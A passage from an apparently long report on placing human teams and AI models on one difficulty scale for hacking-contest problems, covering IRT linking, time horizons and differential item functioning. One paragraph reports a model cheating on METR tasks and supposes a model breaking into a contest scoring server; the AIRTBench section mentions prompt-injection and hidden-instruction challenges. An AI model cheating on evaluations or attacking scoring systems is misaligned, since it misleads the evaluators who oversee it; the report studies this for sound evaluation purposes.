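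Mean-sigma linking can also produce extreme errors in u and v when samples are small. Born, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration*, sometimes found such errors when they simulated repeated tests with 50, 100 or 300 people at a time. The Stocking-Lord method did better. It chooses the u and v that bring the expected total scores on the anchor problems as close together as possible across a range of abilities, so it accounts for the problems' slopes as well as their difficulties. Born and colleagues also cite a recommendation of at least 500 responses per question for the two-parameter formula. A large hacking contest can supply that many human teams, but nobody has 500 sufficiently different AI models.

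The bigger obstacle is that contests rarely publish which teams solved which problems. The public results table for the *Cybench* problems, based on work by Zhang and colleagues, has eight rows, all for AI models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *NYU CTF Bench* lists 400 problems and 15 AI entries, also with no human teams.

Solver counts can partly substitute for full results. If 10% of teams solved a problem and the teams' abilities follow a bell curve, the problem's difficulty is about 2.6 if its slope is 1, but only about 1.8 if its slope is 2. Both slopes fit the same count, so choosing between them requires full results, which show whether the teams that solved the problem were the ones that did well on the rest.

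### Fitting people and models together

An analyst who has full results for both teams and models can skip the conversion by putting them all in one table. The analyst then estimates a single difficulty for each problem and an ability for each team and model, and chooses the scale's zero and unit only once. Statisticians call this joint or concurrent calibration.

A joint fit still assumes that each problem is equally hard for people and models of equal ability, and it can hide cases where that is false. Suppose the table contains 4,000 human teams and 20 models. The models make up only 0.5% of the rows, so the human results almost entirely determine the difficulty estimates. If some problems are much easier for models than for people, those estimates will barely change, and the models' results will fit poorly. The models' estimated abilities then depend heavily on which problems the contest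 included.

Researchers have not yet settled how to put people and models on one scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (November 2026) still lists a joint calibration of people and language models as future work. It adds that related models may not count as separate test-takers.

An analyst can also drop the assumption that each question has a single difficulty shared by people and models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) combines results from people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Each question gets one difficulty for people and a separate measure of how well each AI model does on it, and the researchers estimate how closely the two are related. Each model answers every question 50 times, which gives a success rate for each question instead of a single pass or fail.

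Doing this for hacking problems would take 2,000 runs per model, some lasting hours, if each model made fifty attempts at each of the 40 *Cybench* problems. It also wouldn't give a regulator one number for people and models, but it would show whether one number makes sense, which is worth knowing before anyone writes one into a rule.

Someone who has only solve times for people needs a method that asks for less:

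| Method | Human data | AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor problems | Which teams solved each shared problem | Which models solved each shared problem |
| Joint fit | The same, for enough shared problems to connect the groups | The same, in one table with the people |
| Regression on human time | A time for some of the problems | Which models solved each problem |

### Using human time to label an AI scale

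Liu, Gala and colleagues take the last approach in *BRIDGE*. They never put people in the table. They estimate each task's difficulty from AI results alone, and then use tasks with known human times to find out what the difficulties mean:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line converts the difficulty of any other task into a predicted human time. It also converts a model's ability into a time horizon, because a model with ability θ has a 50% chance of solving a task with difficulty b = θ.

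Liu and colleagues combined AI results from five benchmarks into one table, with 51% of the cells filled. The human times came from METR's 170 software tasks. METR had run each model several times on each task, so Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least half the runs succeeded.

On those 170 tasks, the estimated difficulties accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so the time doubled about every 0.85 units and grew tenfold about every 2.8 units.

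Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times for other benchmarks. For 38 Kaggle contests, they treated submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal as three separate tasks. The predicted times for valid entries ran from under a minute to several hours, while most of those for medals fell between 4 and 64 hours. The order is plausible, but there are no human working times to check the predictions against, because Kaggle doesn't record how many hours a medallist spent on a contest.

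Liu and colleagues also estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by late 2025. The doubling time is close to METR's, but the two-hour horizon is lower than METR's figure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in Liu and colleagues' data, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4. The two-hour estimate falls outside that interval, even though Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks for calibration. One possible reason is that they had results for Claude Opus 4.5 on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs and feature requests.

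### How the method did on hacking problems

*Cybench* offers the most relevant check, because Liu and colleagues did not use its human times to fit the line. The difficulties accounted for 45% of the variation in first solve times, and 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Simpler methods did worse. Predictions based only on the share of models that solved each problem were much too short. Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the problem descriptions, and their estimates were in roughly the right order but too long.

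The 92.3% comes from few problems. Liu and colleagues left out every problem that none of their nine models solved, and they don't state how many remained. At most 40 could remain, so the figure must be 12 out of 13, 24 out of 26 or 36 out of 39. The 95% interval for the method's true success rate is 64% to almost 100% if it is 12 out of 13, and 79% to 98% if it is 36 out of 39.

The problems that remained may also have been similar in length, which would make their times easy to predict. Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and R² refers to the same scale. For 92.3% of predictions to be within a factor of two while R² is only 0.45, about two thirds of the first solve times must lie within a factor of 1.7 of their typical value. Someone who guessed that typical value for every problem would then have been within a factor of two about 81% of the time. (A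 few enormous misses among the other 7.7% could also explain the two figures.)

Leaving out the unsolved problems was reasonable. If every model fails a problem, the formula fits better the higher the problem's difficulty is set, so the results show only that the problem is hard. But a threshold for future models has to refer to problems that current models can't solve. Human results can rank those problems where AI results can't, which is a good reason to want the full contest tables.

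The match between the predictions and the first solve times is also odd. The line was supposed to predict how long a typical expert takes, which is what METR measured. METR thinks its times are probably too long even for a typical expert, because the people it paid knew less about each task than someone who does similar work in their own job. *Cybench* instead records the fastest team's time. In the earlier example with 500 teams, a typical team took 20 times as long as the fastest, so correct predictions of expert time should have been far longer than the first solve times.

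Time that teams spent waiting or working on other problems may have made up the difference, or models may find hacking problems easier than software tasks that take people equally long. Liu and colleagues also allowed each model only 15 steps on a *Cybench* problem, compared with up to 1,000 in their own runs on the other benchmarks, and they acknowledge that some models may have refused requests for security reasons. The step limit and any refusals would make the hacking problems look harder and the predicted times longer. If the match depends on several errors cancelling out, it is weak evidence that the method would work on another contest.

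The data connecting the software tasks to the hacking problems are also sparse. Of the nine models tested on *Cybench*, only GPT-4o also had results on METR's tasks. Most of the others are connected to those tasks through SWE-bench Verified, on which six of METR's models had results. The accuracy of linking benchmarks through shared models depends on each model having the same ability on all three.

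### Is the straight line circular?

Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for using a straight line:

1. Ability in IRT is a logarithmic measure, since θ raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds.
2. If AI capability grows exponentially, ability therefore rises in a straight line over time.
3. METR found that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises in a straight line over time.
4. So ability and the logarithm of the horizon rise together in a straight line.
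5. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it must have the same relationship with the logarithm of human time.

METR's trend appears in step 3, and Liu and colleagues later present their own exponential trend as independent support for it. This is partly circular, because the tasks, the human times and some of the AI results all came from METR, so the result isn't independent evidence about human time. It does show that AI ability rose at a fairly constant rate on a wider set of tasks. The straight line fitted the 170 tasks well, though it could have fitted them poorly, and the fit didn't force newer models to improve steadily, because the IRT formula doesn't include release dates. However, Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that a straight line is wrong for short tasks.

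The estimated pace of progress depends on how the analyst fits the line relating difficulty to human time. Liu and colleagues predicted human time from difficulty, which gave the factor of 2.26 per unit. An analyst could instead predict difficulty from human time and invert the equation. With an R² of 0.81, each unit of difficulty would then multiply human time by about 2.7, and the doubling time would fall from six months to about 4.9. Mean-sigma linking, which uses the ratio of the standard deviations, would give about 5.4 months. Predicting time from difficulty gives the slowest progress of the three. It is the best choice for estimating how long a particular task takes people, but it isn't obviously the best for tracking models.

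### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

A regulator may care more about what a model can do reliably than about what it can do half the time. The IRT formula gives an 80% chance of success when the odds are 4 to 1, so

a(θ − b) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The hardest task a model can do with 80% reliability therefore has a difficulty of θ − 1.39/a, and the line converts this into human time. Suppose, for illustration, that a difficulty of 0 corresponds to 30 minutes. A model with θ = 2 has a 50% horizon of 30 × 2.26², or about 153 minutes. Its horizon at higher success rates depends on the slope:

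| Success rate | Horizon if a = 1 | Horizon if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 153 minutes | 153 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability if they were tested on different tasks. Liu and colleagues found an average slope of 3.92 for METR's tasks but 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

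Slopes are also hard to carry over from one set of tasks to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for the same school maths problems in different languages. The slopes hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.10 between pairs of languages. Some of the disagreement may be estimation noise, but if translating a problem alone can change its slope, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a slope from software tasks applies to hacking.

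A bigger problem with the conversion is that a slope of 3.92 puts the 80% horizon at about three quarters of the 50% horizon, whereas in METR's data, as Metavert summarises them, it is roughly a tenth to a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The formula applies to a task whose difficulty for models is already known, but tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models, as GPT-5's results showed. A model can succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length only if they are short enough that even the unusually hard ones are within its reach. A regulator who knows only how long a task takes people should therefore use a curve fitted directly to human time, as METR does, and accept the much shorter 80% horizon it gives.

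The choice of success rate can change which model is ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is 6.4 hours, about half that of Claude Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon, about 90 minutes, is longer than Opus's. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so either order could be wrong. But a company whose model was close to a threshold would have a strong interest in which rate the regulator picked.

Measuring time horizons at success rates much higher than 80% isn't practical yet. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

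### Too few models

All of these methods need trustworthy IRT estimates of AI models' abilities, but *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that evaluators usually have them. Educational testers developed the standard IRT software for exams with many students and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks tend to have few models and far more questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

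Jiang and colleagues took realistic difficulties and abilities from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results from them, so they could check how well each method recovered the true values. They tested four estimation methods with three versions of the IRT formula, across 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The methods that could gave unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

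Models' abilities are likely to cluster in practice. A typical set of results might contain several weak open-weight models, several strong closed ones and little in between. A problem that all the strong models solve and all the weak ones fail could have a difficulty anywhere in the gap between the two groups. Adding another strong model from the same family wouldn't narrow that range.

A rough calculation shows how little nine models can reveal about a single *Cybench* problem. Suppose the analyst already knows the models' abilities and the problem's slope, which is 1, and each model has a 50% chance of solving it. These are favourable conditions for a slope of 1, because results carry the most information at 50%. The standard error of the difficulty is then

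1/√(9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.67

With Liu and colleagues' conversion, the 95% interval for the problem's human time runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. A steeper slope would narrow this interval, but with realistic model abilities, many of the nine models would be nearly certain to succeed or fail, so their results would provide much less information.

If 500 human teams tried the problem under the same conditions, the standard error would be about 0.09. Even if each team had only a 10% chance of success, it would be about 0.15. Contest organisers therefore have much better evidence than AI evaluators do about how difficult a problem is, at least for people.

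More data on a single model can't fully make up for having few models. Running a model 50 times gives a precise estimate of its success rate on a problem, but if the model saw the solution in training, all 50 runs would benefit.

### What counts as a test-taker, and as a success

Each row in a table of AI results also has to identify the model's scaffold, the software that runs its commands, because the score depends partly on it. If the same model has an excellent scaffold in one benchmark and a poor one in another, an analyst who treats the two as the same test-taker will mistake the difference between scaffolds for a difference in benchmark difficulty.

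Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, deal with this by splitting ability into two parts. In their formula, the chance that a model m with scaffold s solves task j is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's and βⱼ is the task's difficulty. If a model has an ability of 1.5 and its scaffold adds 0.5, the pair has a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 2. A better scaffold that adds 1.5 raises the chance to 73%.

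This makes it much easier to join benchmarks, because leaderboards rarely share the same pairs of model and scaffold but often share models or scaffolds separately. Ge and colleagues used this overlap to combine results from four programming benchmarks. They could also predict how well a new pair would do if they had already seen its model and scaffold separately, and these predictions were significantly better than using each task's average success rate.

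The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which is a useful simplification but probably not always right. A scaffold that explains each tool in detail may help a weak model a lot and a strong one hardly at all. Ge and colleagues also had to leave out agents that use several models or don't disclose which model they use, and attackers could well use both kinds.

For hacking thresholds, the split means that a statement such as "this model is as able as a top-1% team" is incomplete unless it names the scaffold. An unchanged model can cross a threshold after its release if someone writes better software for it. If we borrow Liu and colleagues' conversion and assume a slope of 1, a scaffold improvement worth one unit would raise a 50% horizon from 153 minutes to almost six hours. A regulator could allow for this by testing with the best available scaffold and setting the threshold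 low enough to leave a margin for better ones. The regulator could base that margin on how fast scaffolds had been improving, which separate scaffold estimates would show.

The evaluator then has to decide what to enter in each cell. METR could not produce a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, far more than any choice between linking methods would in the examples above.

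Cheating is harder to define in a hacking contest, where the point is to get into a system in a way its designers didn't expect. Players who find an unintended shortcut usually keep their points. If an evaluator rejects the same shortcut from a model, the model will look less able than people who did the same thing. But if the model got the flag by breaking into the scoring server, we would learn little about how hard the problem was by counting that as a success. The evaluator needs to settle these rules before fitting anything and apply them to people and models alike, which is another reason to have detailed records of how the human teams solved each problem.

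## Problems that are harder for people than for models, and the reverse

Shared problems can link people and models only if each problem is equally hard for a person and a model of equal ability. Test designers say a problem shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups of test-takers with the same overall ability have different chances of solving it. Exam boards look for DIF to find unfair questions. *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on DIF, gives the example of a maths question about tipping a waiter. A student still learning English may get it wrong because they know "tip" only as the end of an object.

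A difference in success rates isn't enough to show DIF. If models solve 90% of a contest's problems and people solve 30%, models will do better on nearly every problem because they are better overall. DIF is the difference that remains after accounting for overall ability. It can also exist when there is no overall difference. The tutorial includes simulated data in which two groups have identical distributions of total scores, although some questions are biased against one of them. So a model that ties with a human team may have solved quite different problems.

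### What a bad anchor does

Suppose an analyst links the human and AI scales using four anchor problems, and one of them is 2 logits easier for models than for people of equal ability. This lowers the anchors' average difficulty in the AI results by half a logit, so the conversion overstates every model's ability by half a logit. If all four anchors are 2 logits easier for models, the error is 2 logits.

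Finding bad anchors is partly circular, because the analyst has to trust some problems to match people and models on ability. Suppose a contest has only cryptography problems and reverse-engineering problems, in which players take apart a finished program to see how it works. Relative to people, models do one logit better on the cryptography than on the reverse engineering. An analyst who trusts the cryptography problems will conclude that models are unusually bad at reverse engineering, while one who trusts the reverse-engineering problems will conclude that models are unusually good at cryptography. Both conclusions fit the results equally well, but the resulting estimates of the models' ability differ by one logit. Matching on total score amounts to trusting the average problem, which is reasonable if DIF is rare but risky if half the problems have it.

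### Two tests for DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers into groups with similar total scores and compares people with chatbots inside each group. In each group, A people succeed and B fail, C chatbot runs succeed and D fail, and N is the total. The test combines the groups into a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A value of 1 means no DIF, and a value below 1 means that the problem favours chatbots. For example:

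| Ability group | People who succeed | Chatbot runs that succeed | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Stronger | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 0.73 | 1.64 |

The ratio is 1.82/5.45, or 0.33, so a chatbot's odds of success are three times those of a person of similar ability. This is a large effect by the usual convention, under which one group's odds must be at least twice the other's.

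Even so, with only 20 chatbot runs, the result isn't statistically significant (the p-value is about 0.10). Five times as many people and runs, with the same success rates, would bring the p-value below 0.001. But if all the extra runs came from the same chatbot, the analyst would learn very little more about chatbots in general.

The other common test, logistic regression, uses each test-taker's exact score instead of sorting them into groups:

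ln(odds of success) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the rest of the test, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the problem favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and may reverse.

Suppose β₀ = −2, β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 0.1. Among test-takers who score 5 on the rest of the test, 27% of people and 18% of chatbots solve the problem. Among those who score 15, 73% of people and 82% of chatbots solve it. The Mantel-Haenszel test could average these opposite effects and find no DIF.

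### Students and chatbots on the same questions

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both tests to a 22-question chemistry exam taken by 931 high-school students and to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. They gave both exams to six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran each chatbot 20 times.

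On the chemistry test the two groups had similar averages, 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but they did well on different questions. Logistic regression flagged ten:

| Question | Students correct | Chatbot runs correct | Direction of the DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Easier for chatbots |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Easier for chatbots |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Easier for chatbots |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Easier for chatbots |
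| 5 | 92% | 80% | Harder for chatbots |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Harder for chatbots |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Harder for chatbots |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Harder for chatbots |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Harder for chatbots |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Harder for chatbots |

Logistic regression also flagged ten questions on the entrance exam. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam, including all 20 that logistic regression had flagged. But the two methods' published results disagree about which group each of those 20 questions favours. For example, the Mantel-Haenszel table lists question 15 as favouring chatbots, although students were more than twice as likely as chatbots to get it right.

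Swapped columns in the Mantel-Haenszel table are a more likely explanation for the chemistry reversals than matching on ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues correctly point out that matching can reverse a raw difference, but it can hardly explain reversals this large and consistent when the group averages in chemistry are only five points apart. The raw chemistry results agree with the logistic regression on all ten questions, so the regression's directions are more trustworthy.

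Two chemistry experts reviewed the questions that logistic regression had flagged. They thought chatbots did well on questions with a clear rule to apply and a common misconception to avoid, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions, and badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every question, since question 16 also required several steps and chatbots did much better on it than students. The experts also knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and they didn't look at any unflagged questions for comparison.

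To see how often the tests raise false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, 50 times for each exam, and looked for DIF between the two groups of people. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many questions at least once, some in 10% of the runs. Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the entrance exam. In chemistry, its false alarms were mostly on three questions, each flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. Success on those three was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the exam, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out. That removes question 5 and leaves nine flagged chemistry questions.

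The placebo test has a gap, because the 60 people were independent of one another and the chatbot runs were not. If a chatbot misreads a diagram once, it will probably misread it in most of its 20 runs. The usual correction for such repeated measurements is

effective sample = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m is the number per chatbot and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same chatbot. If ρ is 0.5, the 120 runs are worth about 11 independent test-takers. A fairer placebo would copy the answers of six students 20 times each with small changes, and it would probably produce many more false alarms. The study is therefore good evidence that these six chatbots found some questions unusually easy or hard, but weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

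### Is a hard exam question also hard for a model?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many more questions, but without matching on ability. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, they gave 21 models questions from four exams, estimated each question's difficulty for the models by fitting the IRT formula with equal slopes to their answers, and compared it with the question's difficulty for people.

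| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation between human and AI difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% |

The last column isn't evidence of DIF, because a class of excellent medical students would also solve most of the hard questions. The correlations are more relevant, but they probably make the mismatch look worse than it is. Over 90% of the models solved three quarters of the medical questions, so there is little variation in AI difficulty to compare with human difficulty. The SAT data also have only three levels of human difficulty.

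These correlations are still much weaker than the −0.91 METR found between the logarithm of human time and models' success on software tasks. Much of the gap may come from exam questions covering a narrower range of difficulty. METR's tasks take people from seconds to many hours, whereas most exam questions take a few minutes at most. In *BRIDGE*, tasks' difficulty for AI models explained 81% of the variation in human time, a correlation of 0.90. If its tasks covered only a quarter of their range of difficulty and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.46.

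Human solving time is a poor guide to which problems are harder for a model when the problems all take people about the same time. This matters to a regulator who sets a threshold at six hours, because the regulator is mostly interested in problems close to six hours.

Where human data is missing, evaluators can ask a model to estimate how hard a problem is for people. *BRIDGE* tried this as a comparison, and Peters relied on it for some of the longer hacking tasks. But stronger models aren't reliably better at estimating human difficulty. When Li and colleagues asked models to rate the exam questions, GPT-5's ratings had an average rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1's had 0.44. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions.

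A model imitates people better when its prompt specifies which skills they lack. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer 15 fraction problems as a typical student would. The difficulties estimated from its answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those from 536 real students. When the prompts described which of five skills each simulated student had mastered, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. Much of the difficulty for students seems to come from particular skills that they lack and the model has, but nobody has a similar list of the skills that contest teams lack.

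A problem's difficulty can change with its language, even when the test-takers stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gave about 100 models the same 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. For each language, the researchers used the problems with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and tested the others for differential item functioning (DIF), a shift in difficulty relative to English. On average they flagged 48% of the problems, and the mean shift was 1.14 logits, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 24% or 76%. On a general-knowledge test they flagged 32% of the questions, with a mean shift of 1.50 logits.

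Estimation error inflates these averages, because random errors make some problems look harder and others easier. But with 100 models, error alone should produce a mean shift of only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits on problems of moderate difficulty. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger ones less. Still, if changing the language can shift a problem's difficulty this much for the same models, it is not safe to assume that a problem is equally hard for people and models.

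### Signs of DIF in hacking contests

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best data on individual contest problems. It tested 12 models on 70 problems about attacking AI systems, usually ten times per problem, and published human results for some of the problems. Only 4 of the 69 people (6%) who tried a problem called "turtle" solved it. Three models also solved it, taking between 18 seconds and 18 minutes. Another problem, "brig1", had the same 6% success rate among people, but no model solved it.

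This looks like DIF, but the evidence is thin. Each of the three models solved "turtle" in only one of its ten runs, so the difference is three successes in about 115 runs versus none in about 115, which could easily be chance. One of the three was Llama 4 Scout, which succeeded in only 1% of its runs overall and may have been lucky or found a shortcut.

The three problems about making an AI system reveal its hidden instructions are more convincing. Between 22% and 31% of the people who tried each one solved it, but the models succeeded in only two of roughly 345 runs. By contrast, five models solved "spanglish", which also had a 31% success rate among people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, succeeded in 62% of its runs on ordinary prompt-injection problems, which involve tricking an AI system with hostile text, but it never solved any of the three about hidden instructions.

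Even this comparison isn't a DIF test, because nobody matched the people and models on ability, and different people tried different problems. While 768 people tried the first of the three problems, only 45 tried "miner", which Claude solved in half its runs. Those 45 may have been much more skilled than the average player.

The human times in *AIRTBench* don't help in judging difficulty. People took an average of 1,296 hours (54 days) to solve "turtle", which clearly includes time they spent on other things. For the same reason, the more than 5,000-fold speed advantage that Dawson and colleagues report for AI on hard problems is a poor measure of working speed.

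In two contests, people and AI agents tried the same new problems. At the campus contest, Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on all 17 problems. The agents succeeded in half of their attempts at cryptography problems but only a sixth of their attempts at reverse engineering, the one category in which people did better. On one logic problem, about 92% of agents succeeded, compared with 44% of human teams.

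Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the other contest, NeuroGrid. It reports that the AI teams' solve rate ranged from 1.68 times the human rate in forensics, where players recover evidence from files, to 5.15 times in secure coding. Results from both contests suggest that people are relatively strong at reverse engineering, but the forensics results differ. Tang and colleagues found that forensics favoured agents, whereas at NeuroGrid the AI teams had their smallest lead there. The campus contest had only four forensics problems, so the difference may be due to which problems the organisers happened to write.

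Hack The Box also reports that the AI advantage grew from 2.4-fold on very easy problems to 3.9-fold on medium ones, then fell to 3-fold on hard ones. Part of this pattern arises because ratios have more room to grow when success is rare. From very easy to easy problems, the solve rate fell from 42.6% to 20.1% for AI teams and from 19.1% to 5.9% for human teams. The ratio rose by about half, from 2.2 to 3.4, but the AI advantage in logits was fairly steady, rising only from 1.15 to 1.39.

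### The data a contest study would need

No published study seems to have tested contest teams and models for DIF. The closest are these comparisons of solve rates, which don't match teams and models on ability. A proper study would need:

- A record of which problems each team opened, as well as which it solved.
- Human teams that didn't use AI, and AI agents that worked without human help. At NeuroGrid, people supervised the AI teams.
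- Problems with no published solution, since memorisation would look like DIF in the models' favour.
- People and models whose abilities overlap. If every model is better than every team, there is nobody to match.
- Many different models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-logit shift on one problem, an analyst needs about 31 independent models, even if half of them solve it and thousands of people have tried it. Testing 40 problems, with a correction for the number of tests, takes about 66.
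- Many problems of each type. If DIF varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 1 logit, four problems show a type's average shift only to within about 1 logit either way, however many models take part. Sixteen would narrow that to half a logit.

Hack The Box probably has much of this data already, since it records when participants open a problem and gave people and AI teams the same 36 problems in its NeuroGrid contest. But those problems cover nine domains, an average of four each, so NeuroGrid alone would provide little evidence about particular types of problem. Combining data from several contests would help.

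### When DIF moves a threshold

Whether DIF matters for a threshold depends mainly on whether it cancels out. With DIF, a model's chance of solving a problem becomes

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b − d)))

where b is the problem's difficulty for people and d is the extra difficulty for models, which is negative if models find the problem easier.

Suppose d varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that some problems favour models and others favour people. Over 40 problems, the average d will typically be about 0.16 away from zero. *BRIDGE* multiplies human time by 2.26 for each unit of difficulty, so this error changes a model's time horizon by about 14%. Using more problems would reduce the error.

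DIF doesn't average out when it runs in the same direction across a whole type of problem. If a quarter of the problems belong to a type that models find 2 units easier, the model's estimated ability rises by about half a unit and its estimated horizon by about 50%. If the whole test consists of that type, the estimated horizon is about five times too long. Adding more problems of the same type would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

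Scattered DIF can also move a threshold if the rule depends on a model's best result. Suppose a regulator collects 20 problems that took people six hours and requires safeguards as soon as a model solves any of them. On average, the problem that suits models best will be about 1.9 units easier for them than its human time suggests. On *BRIDGE*'s scale, that makes it equivalent to a problem that takes people about 80 minutes. Requiring safeguards only once a model solves half of the problems would largely avoid this.

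DIF is most dangerous when a type of problem is unusually hard for models, because the threshold then takes effect too late. Contest organisers may soon choose such problems on purpose. To keep contests worthwhile for people, Tang and colleagues recommend problems that people can solve but that are "operationally hard" for AI agents, for example because they involve many steps in a web browser. If organisers take this advice, a model that solves only a few contest problems could be much more capable than a person who solves the same number.

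DIF can also disappear quickly. In one of Tang and colleagues' reverse-engineering problems, the program needed a display and the agent's computer had none, so the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. It solved the problem after a person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. Much of the difficulty came from the agent's set-up, which a developer could fix in an afternoon. A problem that was much harder for models than for people in 2025 may therefore be equally hard for both a year later, so evaluators need to retest their anchors for each generation of models and agent software.

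### Dropping the flagged problems

One remedy is to remove every problem with DIF and compare people and models on the rest, which can change the result a great deal. On all 22 questions of the chemistry test, chatbots led students by 76% to 71%. Without the ten questions that logistic regression flagged, they led by 85% to 73%, more than twice the margin. Six of the ten favoured students and four favoured chatbots, so removing them helped the chatbots.

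Neither margin is the true one. The shorter test includes only questions on which the two groups behave alike, so it omits much of the full test's content, such as reading diagrams of solutions. The same selection could remove most reverse-engineering problems from a hacking test. The remaining problems would allow a more reliable comparison of people and models, but they would no longer represent hacking.

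Exam boards don't automatically drop a question flagged because one group does better on it than equally able people in another. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical-school entrance exam with a question on childhood illnesses that women answered better than men of similar ability. Experts attributed this to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses, however they learn about them. By the same reasoning, evaluators should keep a problem that is unusually easy for models if it tests something attackers need, and drop it if the advantage comes from a memorised solution.

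An evaluator can also keep flagged problems in the test without using them as anchors. The unflagged problems then link the two scales, and each flagged problem gets separate difficulties for people and models. The flagged problems still help to rank models against one another, but not against people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* did something similar with two survey questions about malware. Relative to the other questions, these were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people.

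If DIF mostly follows the type of problem, it is better to report a separate result for each type. A regulator might learn that a model matches the top 1% of teams at cryptography but only the median team at reverse engineering, which a single score would hide. Each type would need its own anchors and enough problems to give a stable result. The regulator could then set a threshold for each skill an attack requires, so that a very high score in cryptography couldn't make up for an inability to reverse engineer a program.

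## Whether puzzle results predict real attacks

Separate scores for each skill would still measure only a model's contest performance. Real attackers need some skills that contests don't test, and often don't need the ones that contests test hardest. A contest score can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is.

### What contests leave out

Organisers simplify an attack so that a team can finish a problem in hours and a server can mark the answer. They leave out at least six things:

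- Finding a target. Players get the address of the system they have to break into. A spy who wants one company's secrets has to find a way in first, so the score overstates the danger to that company. A criminal who will rob anyone can pick the easiest victims, so there the score understates the danger. A model with a 1% chance against each of 1,000 companies would break into ten of them on average.
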